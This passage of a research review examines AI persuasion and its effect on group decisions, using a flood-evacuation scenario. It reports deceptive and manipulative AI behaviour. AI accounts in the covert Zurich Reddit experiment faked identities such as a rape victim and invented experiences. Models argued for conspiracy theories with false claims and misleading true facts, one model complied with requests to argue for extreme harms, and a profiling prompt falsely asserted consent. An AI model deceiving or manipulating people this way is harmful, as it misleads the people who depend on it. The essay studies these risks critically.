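An AI can also take the role of a fellow listener. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), an AI tried to persuade 480 people in Japan to eat more regular or better-balanced meals. In three of the four conditions, a second AI called Yuu joined the conversation as another listener. Yuu expressed scepticism at first. In two conditions it began to agree in the third of five turns, and in the other it never agreed. Some participants had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

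People's attitudes changed 0.63 points more on a five-point scale when Yuu agreed with the argument after a friendly chat than when it chatted but remained unconvinced. Participants also said they became much more accepting of the argument at the moment Yuu agreed.

But the experiment found less than the title suggests. Compared with having no second AI, a persuaded Yuu increased attitude change by about 0.27 points after a friendly chat and reduced it by about 0.16 without one, and neither difference was statistically significant. An unconvinced Yuu had a clearer effect, reducing attitude change by 0.36 points. Part of the jump in the third turn may also have been a recovery, because Yuu's early doubts had made people less accepting than those who talked to the persuader alone.

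So it isn't clear that staging a conversion persuades people better than simply making the argument. But the friendly chat did make a difference, and a phone assistant used for years would be much more familiar to its owner than Yuu was after five exchanges. If the assistant first questioned the radio's advice and then accepted it, its owner might think someone had checked the advice.

### Human pressure and AI reasons

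*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), a study from a neuroscience laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank, compares a human group with a single AI voice, so it does not directly test whether several AI voices are as hard to resist as several people. In the study, 165 people faced 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In 12 of them, participants first heard an answer that most people would reject.

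Some people heard the verdict from six actors who posed as fellow participants on a video call. Others heard it from a synthetic voice they believed was an autonomous AI, which gave the verdict either alone or with a sentence or two of reasons. A control group answered without hearing anyone else.

| Source of the answer | Conformity index (lower means more conformity) | Spoken answers that differed from written ones |
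|---|---|---|
| Six people | 1.12 | 56% |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI verdict only | 1.56 | 0.8% |

Participants conformed about as much to the AI that gave reasons as to the six people, and less to the AI that gave only a verdict. But those in the human group often said one thing aloud and wrote another on their own form, which suggests they were avoiding disapproval. Participants who heard an AI almost never did this. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons changed what participants really thought.

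The experiment doesn't establish that the effect is particular to AI, because the six people never gave reasons, which might have worked just as well coming from a person. The index is also puzzling. The paper defines it as the distance from the control group's baseline answers, so a low score would normally be a sign of independence, yet the paper interprets low scores as conformity. The gap between spoken and written answers is easier to interpret.

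In the flood, asking each neighbour to write down a view could reveal their doubts if they are going along with each other out of politeness. But if an AI's reasons have convinced them, they will write down the AI's answer.

### Changing the share of AI in a group

In all these experiments, one person at a time interacted with the AI. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, instead put people and AI agents together in groups of 24 and varied the share of agents from 0 to 75%. The task was to describe an abstract shape made of geometric pieces.

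All the players saw the same shape for 40 rounds. In each round, the software paired them at random, and each partner described the shape in one sentence without seeing the other's. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. Higher scores earned players more money, so everyone had a reason to settle on the same description. Players knew that some partners might be AI, but not how many.

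| Share of AI agents | People | Agents | Agreement in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 |

Agreement is the average similarity between the final descriptions of every pair of players, where 1 means identical. Three agents seemed to help the group agree, and the agents tended to adopt the people's way of describing the shape. Agreement fell with eight or twelve agents and recovered with eighteen, but with eighteen the group settled on the agents' wording. The group with three agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the one with eighteen used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical".

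Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents all running on the same model, so they described the shape in similar ways from the first round and changed their descriptions less than people did. People kept getting similar descriptions from different partners and shifted towards them. Three copies of one model can look like a consensus in the same way, though people in this study also had a financial reason to join the consensus.

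The recovery in the score at 75% agents mostly reflects agents agreeing with each other, because 153 of the 276 possible pairs in that group consisted of two agents and only 15 of two people. The people did move towards the agents' descriptions, but they were less happy with the final wording than people in the group with three agents. In groups with fewer agents, people were reluctant to adopt descriptions from partners they thought were AI. That reluctance disappeared at 75%, but the evidence is weak because the group included only six people.

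A bigger problem is that the study appears to have run only one group for each share of agents. Players in a group influence each other, so one group that happened to find a good description early, or to split into factions, could produce much of the pattern. The percentages also depend on the model. When the researchers used a smaller model for the eight agents in the 33.3% condition, agreement was 0.725 instead of 0.534.

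No description of the shape was correct, and players did well just by matching each other. In a flood, neighbours also need to be right about whether the road is under water. These percentages therefore can't reliably show how many AI systems it would take to sway five neighbours. The change in wording may be more relevant. If several assistants call the road "partially affected", the group might adopt that phrase and lose the more useful detail that water is coming over the culvert.

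### Several apps and one false report

Different models can still repeat the same error if they all read the same false report. For example, the radio system, the weather app and the phone assistant might all find and repeat a false post that the north road is open. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) calls it "trust laundering" when people trust a claim because several agents repeat it, even though the repetition adds no evidence. During the tsunami warning in Hawaii, users reported false information from both Grok and Google's AI summaries, but it's unclear from the reports whether the errors had a common source.

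Even two copies of one model could provide separate observations if one uses the river gauge and the other uses a road camera. They might still misread their data in the same way, but each would add new information. So the neighbours need to know how and when each system got its information about the road, which matters more than how many systems agree. Otherwise, three assistants could give them the confirmation they want in seconds, and they might stop looking even though nobody has checked the road.

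Counting the same report three times could change the group's decision. Suppose, as before, that the report behind all three answers is right 70% of the time, and that the neighbour who saw water over the culvert is right 90% of the time about whether the road is flooded. If the group weighs the report once against her account, it will put the chance that the road is dry at about 21%. If it treats the three assistants as independent, it will put that chance at 59%, and the five might set out.

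## Covert AI on a public forum, and influence outside the laboratory

Almost everyone in the experiments so far had agreed to take part in research, even if they didn't know its real purpose. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in a study. They posted AI-written comments on Reddit, a large discussion site, from accounts that looked like ordinary users' accounts. The experiment is rare evidence of how well AI persuades outside the laboratory, and many research ethicists condemned it.

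### The Zurich experiment

The researchers chose r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta", a public mark of success, to replies that convince them to reconsider.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that to produce each comment, software first filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another LLM had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third version was a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

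For each post, the AI wrote 16 possible replies, and another LLM picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The software waited a random time, usually around 15 minutes, before posting, presumably to make the reply look human.

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13–25% |
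| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on past successes | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The personalised AI had a higher success rate than about 98% of the forum's experts, defined as users with at least 30 deltas. But it did only slightly better than the generic AI, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Profiling people without their permission therefore gave the researchers almost no measurable gain, which fits the laboratory finding that personal data adds little to political persuasion.

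The comparison with humans is weaker than the comparison between the three versions. The researchers didn't randomly assign posts to a human or an AI, and the AI answered only posts that were suitable for it. The figure for humans also includes every direct reply, however little effort went into it. Comparing the AI with experts helps, but the experts still chose which posts to answer.

The researchers also dropped every post that someone later deleted, which left 478 of the original 1,061. An author who loses interest in a discussion may delete the post and is also unlikely to award a delta, so excluding deleted posts could have inflated the success rates. The Decoder reports that the AI accounts earned 137 deltas. At least 1,532 of their comments survive, so the overall rate was no higher than 9%. That is still about three times the human figure, though the researchers don't explain whether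 they excluded deleted posts there too. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the study did not control for bots and trolls among the users, or for how the delta system works.

A delta also shows only that someone publicly conceded a point. It doesn't show how far their opinion moved, or whether the change lasted.

According to the researchers, users never raised the concern that an AI might have written the comments. But Reddit's chief legal officer, quoted in Deccan Herald, said the company had detected many of the fake accounts. By the time the moderators published a list in April 2025, Reddit had removed all but 13 of the roughly 34 accounts. A group can't count on this kind of protection in an emergency, because people may act on a message within minutes, while a platform may take days to remove the account that posted it.

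### Consent and the withdrawal of the results

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told users the following month. According to *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the AI had posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

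The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI but defended the study, arguing that the subject was important enough to justify it, that disclosure would have made it impossible, and that people on this forum ask for arguments against their views. The last point is true, but those people hadn't agreed to let strangers profile them or falsely claim to have been raped. The manual checks for harm are not very reassuring, because the invented testimony passed them.

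The moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They also argued that the study revealed nothing new, since OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without involving unwitting users. But the experiment did add something, because asking people to rate arguments doesn't show whether those arguments change minds in a live discussion. That doesn't settle whether it added enough to justify deceiving people.

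Some critics focused on individuals. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), says study participants are providing a service, so researchers must tell them about even low risks. Others worried more about the community. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether the forum can still serve its purpose if its users suspect they are talking to bots. Consent from each post's author wouldn't fully answer her objection, because other users read the comments too.

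According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" before it began. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but the advice wasn't binding. The moderators also say the committee had approved arguments based on people's values, and the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

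The researchers' instructions to the profiling model, which 404 Media published, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and told the model that it needn't consider ethics or privacy.

It remains unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left before the study began and that none of its researchers or students were working on it at the time. Yet the researchers cited the university's approval, and its ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

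The moderators asked the university to prevent publication. The commission replied that it had no power to do so, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because they were important and the risks were minimal. Reddit then banned the remaining accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised more fully and withheld the results from publication because of the protests, not because anyone had shown the figures to be wrong.

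Researchers can study hidden influence on people who know they are in a study. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants agreed to take part, talked with an AI that had a secret incentive, and learned about the incentive afterwards. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants knew they were talking to an AI and that it might give them inaccurate information. Everyone who heard the case for a conspiracy received a corrective debriefing before leaving.

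These methods make the situation less realistic, since people who expect false information may be more careful. On Reddit, the researchers might have compromised by asking the moderators for permission and recruiting users who agreed to let AI accounts answer some of their posts over the next few months. Even that would be unacceptable in a real flood, where people might act on a false message before anyone could debrief them.

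### What the AI accounts wrote

Reddit allowed the moderators to release the surviving comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used an LLM to label all 1,532 of them.

| What the comment did | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with or corrected someone | 93.3% |
| Cited an outside source, such as a law or a report | 74.8% |
| Agreed with or conceded something | 72.6% |
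| Spoke from supposed personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referred to someone else's identity, such as their religion or politics | 46.1% |
| Claimed an identity of its own | 42.9% |
| Appealed to what people generally believe or expect | 15.5% |
| Claimed formal qualifications or expertise | 3.9% |

About two thirds of the comments (67.2%) claimed an identity, referred to someone else's, or did both. The AI rarely claimed qualifications and much more often relied on experiences it couldn't have had. In the flooded building, an AI account might post in the residents' chat, "I've just driven the north road and it's fine." The five neighbours would have no qualifications to check, and they might give this claim as much weight as the true report about the culvert.

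Jaidka and Ahmed compare these figures with earlier studies of human comments on the same forum. Most human counterarguments made no claim to authority, and the rest relied on personal experience more often than outside sources. Humans agreed about as often as they disagreed. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the AI reversed the human pattern on every dimension.

But the human comments came from other discussions, so differences in topic could explain some of the gap. Length could explain more of it, since the typical AI comment had 226 words, enough for both a source and an anecdote. The forum also requires direct replies to challenge the post, while replies further down can agree with it. If the human figures include many of those later replies, the 93% rate of disagreement may be weak evidence about AI. Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge that researchers still need to compare human and AI comments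 from the same discussions.

The labels are also uncertain. Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors, but for the authority labels they relied on an earlier validation of the same scheme. The labels record whether a comment cited a source, but not whether the source existed or supported the claim.

The analysis doesn't show which tactics worked, because it doesn't compare the comments that earned deltas with those that didn't. The invented experiences may have persuaded people, or the AI's ordinary arguments may have been enough without them. The heavy use of outside sources fits the laboratory evidence that people find facts persuasive.

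### Where is the effect in the real world?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found very few signs that AI had changed the American midterm elections in November, although Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. They lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that effective AI messages should have produced a late swing toward the Republicans.

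This is weak evidence about AI conversation. The laboratory results that impressed people came mostly from chatbots that could respond to what someone said, which an advertisement made with AI can't do. Many other things also affect an election, so the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements.

Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more relevant. A few campaigns used chatbots to text voters, and one reported that only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied. Of those who did, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is much longer than the typical 14-minute laboratory conversation, although an hour of texting may include long gaps.

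Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that attention is the main obstacle. Experiments pay participants to talk to a chatbot, while a campaign has to reach people first and compete with everything else on their phones. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48–75 with an LLM and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching them. An LLM can write a message for almost nothing, but this saves a campaign only about a quarter to a half of the total.

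One reply to this scepticism is that real effects may be too small to detect. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people, 1.7% reply, and the chatbot changes one vote for every ten replies. The campaign would gain 170 votes, which could decide a close local race but would never show up in a poll. But 170 votes out of 100,000 people is a small effect, so accepting this reply means accepting much of Tadepalli's case.

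Another reply is that successful persuasion may be hidden. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out that watchdogs can't see private conversations with chatbots. Tadepalli also cites foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, including five in OpenAI's first report on the subject, none of which gained a real audience. But OpenAI caught those operations, and more skilful ones may have escaped notice. The Zurich accounts ran for months, and the moderators learned about them only because the researchers told them.

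Secrecy can't fully explain the lack of evidence, though. Someone who believes in hidden effects can use that lack to support almost any claim about their size. Campaign consultants also have good reason to boast about a method that works, and across thousands of races some of them probably would.

It may also be too early to judge. Hackenburg and colleagues released their results in June 2026, only five months before the midterms, and organisations need time to learn how to use a new tool. However, campaigns were willing to spend heavily on AI advertisements, so they weren't slow to adopt AI in general.

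In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) gives more weight to the lack of visible effects outside the lab than to the experiments. Linch guesses that AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include building relationships and attracting attention, which the experiments hardly test.

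Linch also considers the Zurich experiment unusually realistic because people who misuse AI will lie too. In an OpenAI test, human raters put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, while the Zurich accounts reached the 98th. Ordinary tests may therefore underestimate what AI can do. But the two tests measured different things, and the Zurich team combined several models and chose the best of 16 replies, so the gap doesn't show how much the lying or the live setting contributed.

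The Zurich results can be reconciled with those from the midterms. The people on r/ChangeMyView weren't paid, but they had asked for counterarguments and expected to read them, so the AI didn't have to win their attention. The campaign that texted voters did, and failed. The two cases suggest that AI persuasion can work outside the laboratory when people are already looking for what it offers.

### Whether a crisis removes the barriers

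People in an emergency are usually looking for information. The five neighbours already want a flood bulletin, whereas a campaign text interrupts people who didn't ask for it. The neighbours also have no long-held opinion about the north road, unlike voters who have supported the same party for years. With the mobile network down, the radio is almost their only source of news.

The difference in reach could be large. If a message changes the mind of one in ten people who pay attention to it (again an invented figure), and all five neighbours are listening, it will change an average of 0.5 minds and have about a 41% chance of changing at least one. At a reply rate of 1.7%, a campaign would have to text nearly 300 people to have the same average effect.

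But a crisis creates its own barriers to influence, because milling leads people to consult each other and check official sources. The neighbours can see for themselves whether the water is rising on the stairs, while a voter may never test a misleading claim about immigration policy. The widely shared fake picture of a bridge collapse also suggests that attention doesn't guarantee action.

These checks work better when the neighbours can reach a source independent of the AI. If one of them has a working phone, they could compare the broadcast with the official flood warning. Otherwise they can still talk to each other, but four of them know only what they heard about the road on the radio. A deadline also limits checking, so the barriers to AI persuasion are probably weakest in a sudden emergency with only one working channel, and stronger in a slow emergency with many.

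No study has tested this argument directly. The midterms and the Zurich experiment involved no danger, and the staged evacuations didn't vary how many sources of information people had. Researchers could run flood drills with volunteers who know that some messages may be false. Some groups would have only a radio, and others would also have a working phone. Researchers could measure how often each group checks a message and how often a false one changes its decision. The volunteers would probably be more suspicious than people in a real flood, but this would affect both kinds of group, so the comparison could still show how much a second source helps.

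## Truthfulness instructions, refusals, corrections and organised dissent

The five people have only a radio and nothing to check its broadcasts against, so they depend partly on how the AI system behind it behaves. The station can instruct the system to use only accurate information, and the developer can train it to refuse harmful requests. If both of these safeguards fail, someone may still correct the error, or the group may catch it by looking for objections.

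### Telling an AI to be truthful

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, including one that tested a truthfulness instruction. Their paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, was previously titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. An AI was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. In the first three experiments, fact-checking software judged 91% of the theories false, so an AI that argued for one was usually misleading people.

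| AI model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
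| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

Without the truthfulness instruction, GPT-4o moved people towards a theory about as far as it moved them away from one. Removing its safeguards made little difference, because the standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Participants also rated its arguments for a theory as stronger and more informative than its arguments against. But large shifts were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

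Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about 60% less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but left it about as effective at debunking them. In about 15% of conversations, it didn't argue for the theory as instructed and often ended up arguing against it while laying out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points on average in these conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it was 64% as persuasive as the standard version. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop in persuasion mainly to the conversations in which the model argued against the theory, but by a rough calculation these explain a little under half of it, and the rest came from weaker persuasion when the model argued for the theory.

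The researchers tested the truthfulness instruction in a separate experiment rather than assigning it at random. Its participants averaged 48 years old, compared with 59 in the experiment with standard GPT-4o. The researchers also withdrew the permission to invent evidence that the models had in the other three experiments, which could account for some of the effect. But debunking worked about as well as before, so the new participants weren't simply harder to persuade.

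In the fourth experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved as if it already had such an instruction. Although it had permission to lie, it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations, compared with 88–97% for the other three models. It usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points among people who were supposed to hear the case for it.

False beliefs also spread less than one might expect. Participants in this experiment wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the chat and said how likely they were to post it. The proportion who would post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, and rose by at most nine points, depending on the model, after they heard the case for it. So if a private assistant misleads one of the five neighbours, she may keep the false claim to herself. But people probably speak more freely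 to four neighbours than to the public, and a false broadcast reaches everyone without anyone repeating it.

### Misleading facts and missing ones

An AI can follow a truthfulness instruction and still mislead people by using true statements to create a false impression, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. They found that in the quarter of conversations where the AI's case for the theory was most accurate, belief in it still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 with the truthfulness instruction.

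Listeners could hear on the radio that the council resurfaced the north road last year, that it runs on higher ground than the south road, and that nobody has reported an accident there tonight. All of this could be true even if the north road were under half a metre of water, so a fact-checker going through each claim would find nothing wrong. A better instruction might require the system to give the strongest reason against its advice, or to say when somebody last saw the road, but the experiments didn't test either.

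Early in a crisis, the facts may not be established yet. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied conspiracy theories within days of two shootings: the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 472 and 1,042 participants, respectively, all held some conspiratorial view of the event. They talked with an AI that tried to change their minds, read a list of known facts, or chatted with an AI about something else.

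Compared with the unrelated chat, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points after the first shooting and 7.5 after the second. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points. Because almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the AI relied less on facts and logic than it did in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It talked more about how much was still unknown, asked more open questions, and more often told people to look for credible sources.

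This suggests that a truthful AI can still be useful when it knows little, because it can say so. But someone judging a conspiracy theory can wait for the investigation, whereas if the five people wait, they are in effect deciding to stay. A radio bulletin is also more like the list of facts than the conversation, because listeners can't ask questions.

People may also stop admitting their own uncertainty once an AI has given an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which access to AI advice cut how often people withheld judgment by about 16 percentage points and cut their accuracy by about 18. Higher stakes made no clear difference to either result. If the radio has no reliable information about whether the north road is dry, it should say so, because listeners are unlikely to question its answer themselves.

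### Refusing to persuade

Models usually refuse when someone asks for direct help with a serious crime, but they may agree to persuade somebody else to commit it. Kowal, Timm and Godbout introduced a test for this in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025). One AI tries to persuade a second AI playing the listener, and a third judges whether the first made a real attempt, but not whether the attempt worked.

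The research organisation FAR.AI published results for newer models in February 2026. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion less than 10% of the time on topics such as mass murder and human trafficking. Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempted it almost every time, up from 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

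Gemini's rate was about 90% when it did little reasoning before answering and about 25% when it did a lot, while the other two models stayed near zero either way. Rates also rose and fell from one Gemini release to the next. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, which Kowal and colleagues discuss, likewise found that the model used manipulation more than earlier models. Google saw no evidence that it manipulated more effectively, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule this out. An emergency service would therefore have to test the exact version and settings it plans to use, and test again after every update.

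A model that refused every request to argue for extreme harm would still offer little protection in the flood. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for extreme harm, but its successor, Opus 4.6, promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations when Costello and colleagues told it to. A request to persuade people to leave by the north road would look less suspicious, because emergency services routinely make such requests, and the model would have no reason to refuse unless it had information that the road was under water.

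A station without internet access might also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. In a five-week training project in January 2026, Begmuratov ran FAR.AI's test on four such models, using 100 statements promoting conspiracy theories. The models tried to persuade in 85–100% of cases. Safety training in small models was also less effective in Uzbek conversations, which is a concern for emergency broadcasts in less common languages.

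### Correcting a false message

Corrections more than reversed the AI's effect on belief in the conspiracy experiments. After the AI had argued for a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants in writing that it might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, which left participants 5.8 and 3.2 points less convinced, respectively, than when they started.

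These conditions were close to ideal for a correction. It came within minutes, everyone received it, and the second AI could read the whole earlier conversation and the instructions behind it. Participants also had to confirm that they understood they had probably heard false claims. The researchers didn't test the written admission and the rebuttal separately, so either could have produced most of the effect.

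In the flood, a correction is useful only if the five people hear it before they reach the culvert. If they leave at midnight and the station corrects itself at 12:20, they will hear it only if they took the radio with them. A correction in the same synthetic voice also leaves them with two contradictory bulletins. The station would help them by saying exactly which statement was wrong and how it found out, for example that a fire crew has just seen water over the road.

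### AI as the dissenter

A group can also protect itself by making sure that someone objects. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), Córdova, Chiang and colleagues had 138 groups of three choose the best of three job candidates. It was a hidden-profile task, so members had to share their private facts to identify the best one.

In two thirds of the groups, an AI followed the text chat and intervened when it judged this would help. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate by presenting an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It didn't know the facts about the candidates, so it couldn't steer anyone towards the right answer. It wrote to everyone in some groups and to each member privately in others.

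The right answer was reached by 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) without AI and 26 of 46 (56.5%) with either kind of AI. This is the best evidence so far that an AI can improve a group's decision without knowing the answer, and is more encouraging than the charity study, in which facilitators barely changed agreement. Groups also revealed more of the private facts about the best candidate when the AI wrote to everyone, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 without AI.

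Córdova and colleagues counted a group as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading the third member in groups where two already had the right answer. Counting majority votes as well would help to settle this. The experiment also can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because the same AI also provided the summaries and prompts.

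Dissent is harder when some group members have power over others. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 Koreans into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior got a bonus, and different background information led the two sides to prefer different options. Every group made one decision without AI and one with an AI that posted its own counterarguments after every eight messages. In half the groups, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own views. The seniors didn't know about this.

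| Juniors' average ratings (1 to 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Liked the overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The private channel was meant to protect juniors by having the AI post their ideas without naming them, but it made them feel less safe and more marginalised. Seniors often dismissed the AI's messages. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior whose idea was dismissed this way couldn't defend it without revealing that it was theirs. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's turn to post, and some disliked how it reworded their ideas.

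Ordinary counterarguments from the AI did not have this drawback. Juniors felt about as safe as they did without AI and were more satisfied, perhaps because they no longer disagreed alone. By contrast, the contrarian AI teammates in Yan and colleagues' experiment made people feel less safe. Those teammates were not disclosed as AI and kept challenging people, whereas this AI was openly identified as one and mostly asked gentle questions.

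Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, so the exact figures are uncertain. The experiment also gives no evidence that the AI improved decisions, since the tasks had no correct answer and participants rated the outcome themselves. Juniors can be happier with a discussion without changing its outcome, and the final choice matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

Suppose the neighbour who saw water over the culvert rents her flat from one of the other four, who wants to leave. An AI in the group chat could help by asking whether anyone has seen the road tonight. It would do harm if it took her private message and posted, as its own view, that the road might be flooded, because the others wouldn't know that the report came from someone who was there. The five don't need an AI for this. They can agree that before anyone leaves, one of them must argue for staying and everyone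 must say what they have seen themselves.

### Labels and warnings

Three research teams tested whether telling people about an AI's nature or methods makes it less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw a prominent label identifying it as an AI. Others saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it was to argue for and the requirement to hide its goal.

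Orchinik and Rand (2026) studied 3,208 American participants in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before a political chat, they gave some participants a short general warning that LLMs make mistakes, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side.

In *AI Watchdog* (2026), Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested software that monitors a conversation and warns the user about manipulative tactics such as flattery or favouring a brand. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI that used these tactics.

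| Measure | AI's influence without it | AI's influence with it | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label saying it is an AI | 12.6-point shift | 13.1-point shift | Didn't seem more manipulative |
| Label plus its goal and instructions | 12.6-point shift | 6.3-point shift | People noticed the persuasion and argued back more |
| General warning beforehand | 8.4-point shift | 46% smaller | No clear change in trust in AI |
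| Alerts during the chat | 71.7% followed its advice | 53.7% followed it | No clear change in awareness |

The label alone had no effect, probably because 98–99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. A label would be more informative for radio listeners, since many can't recognise a synthetic voice. But *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that written policy messages were about equally persuasive whether they were labelled as written by an AI or a human expert. Listeners may have other reasons to want to know that a voice is synthetic, but they can't rely on that knowledge to protect them from persuasion.

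Revealing the chatbot's goal and instructions halved its influence and made people more aware of that influence. But disclosure works only if the operator is honest about the goal, and it can't expose unintentional errors. For example, a flood radio with an out-of-date map has no hidden goal, and its published instructions would look reassuring.

The alerts reduced influence without making people better at spotting manipulation. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message, so a survey of awareness would have missed the benefit. However, the result needs repeating because each group had about 30 people. Neither explaining the tactics beforehand nor showing alerts that required a written response had a clear effect on whether people followed the advice. Orchinik and Rand's advance warning did work, but their experiments were far larger and dealt with political opinions.

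A general warning could also make people ignore good advice. Nobody in these experiments talked to an AI that was trying to help them avoid danger. Suppose a broadcast telling the five to leave raises each person's probability of voting to leave from 0.40 to 0.60, and a warning on the radio halves the increase. If they vote independently, the probability that a majority votes to leave falls from 0.683 to 0.500. This protects them if the road is flooded, but makes them less likely to escape if the road is dry and the building is unsafe. The warning is worth having only if the broadcasts are wrong often enough, or the mistakes it prevents are bad enough, to outweigh the harm from ignoring good advice.

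### Checking against the world

The five need a way to resist a wrong broadcast without resisting a right one. The closest evidence comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. For the first four, some had an AI that always argued for the right answer and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. The fifth conversation tested how much they now trusted it.

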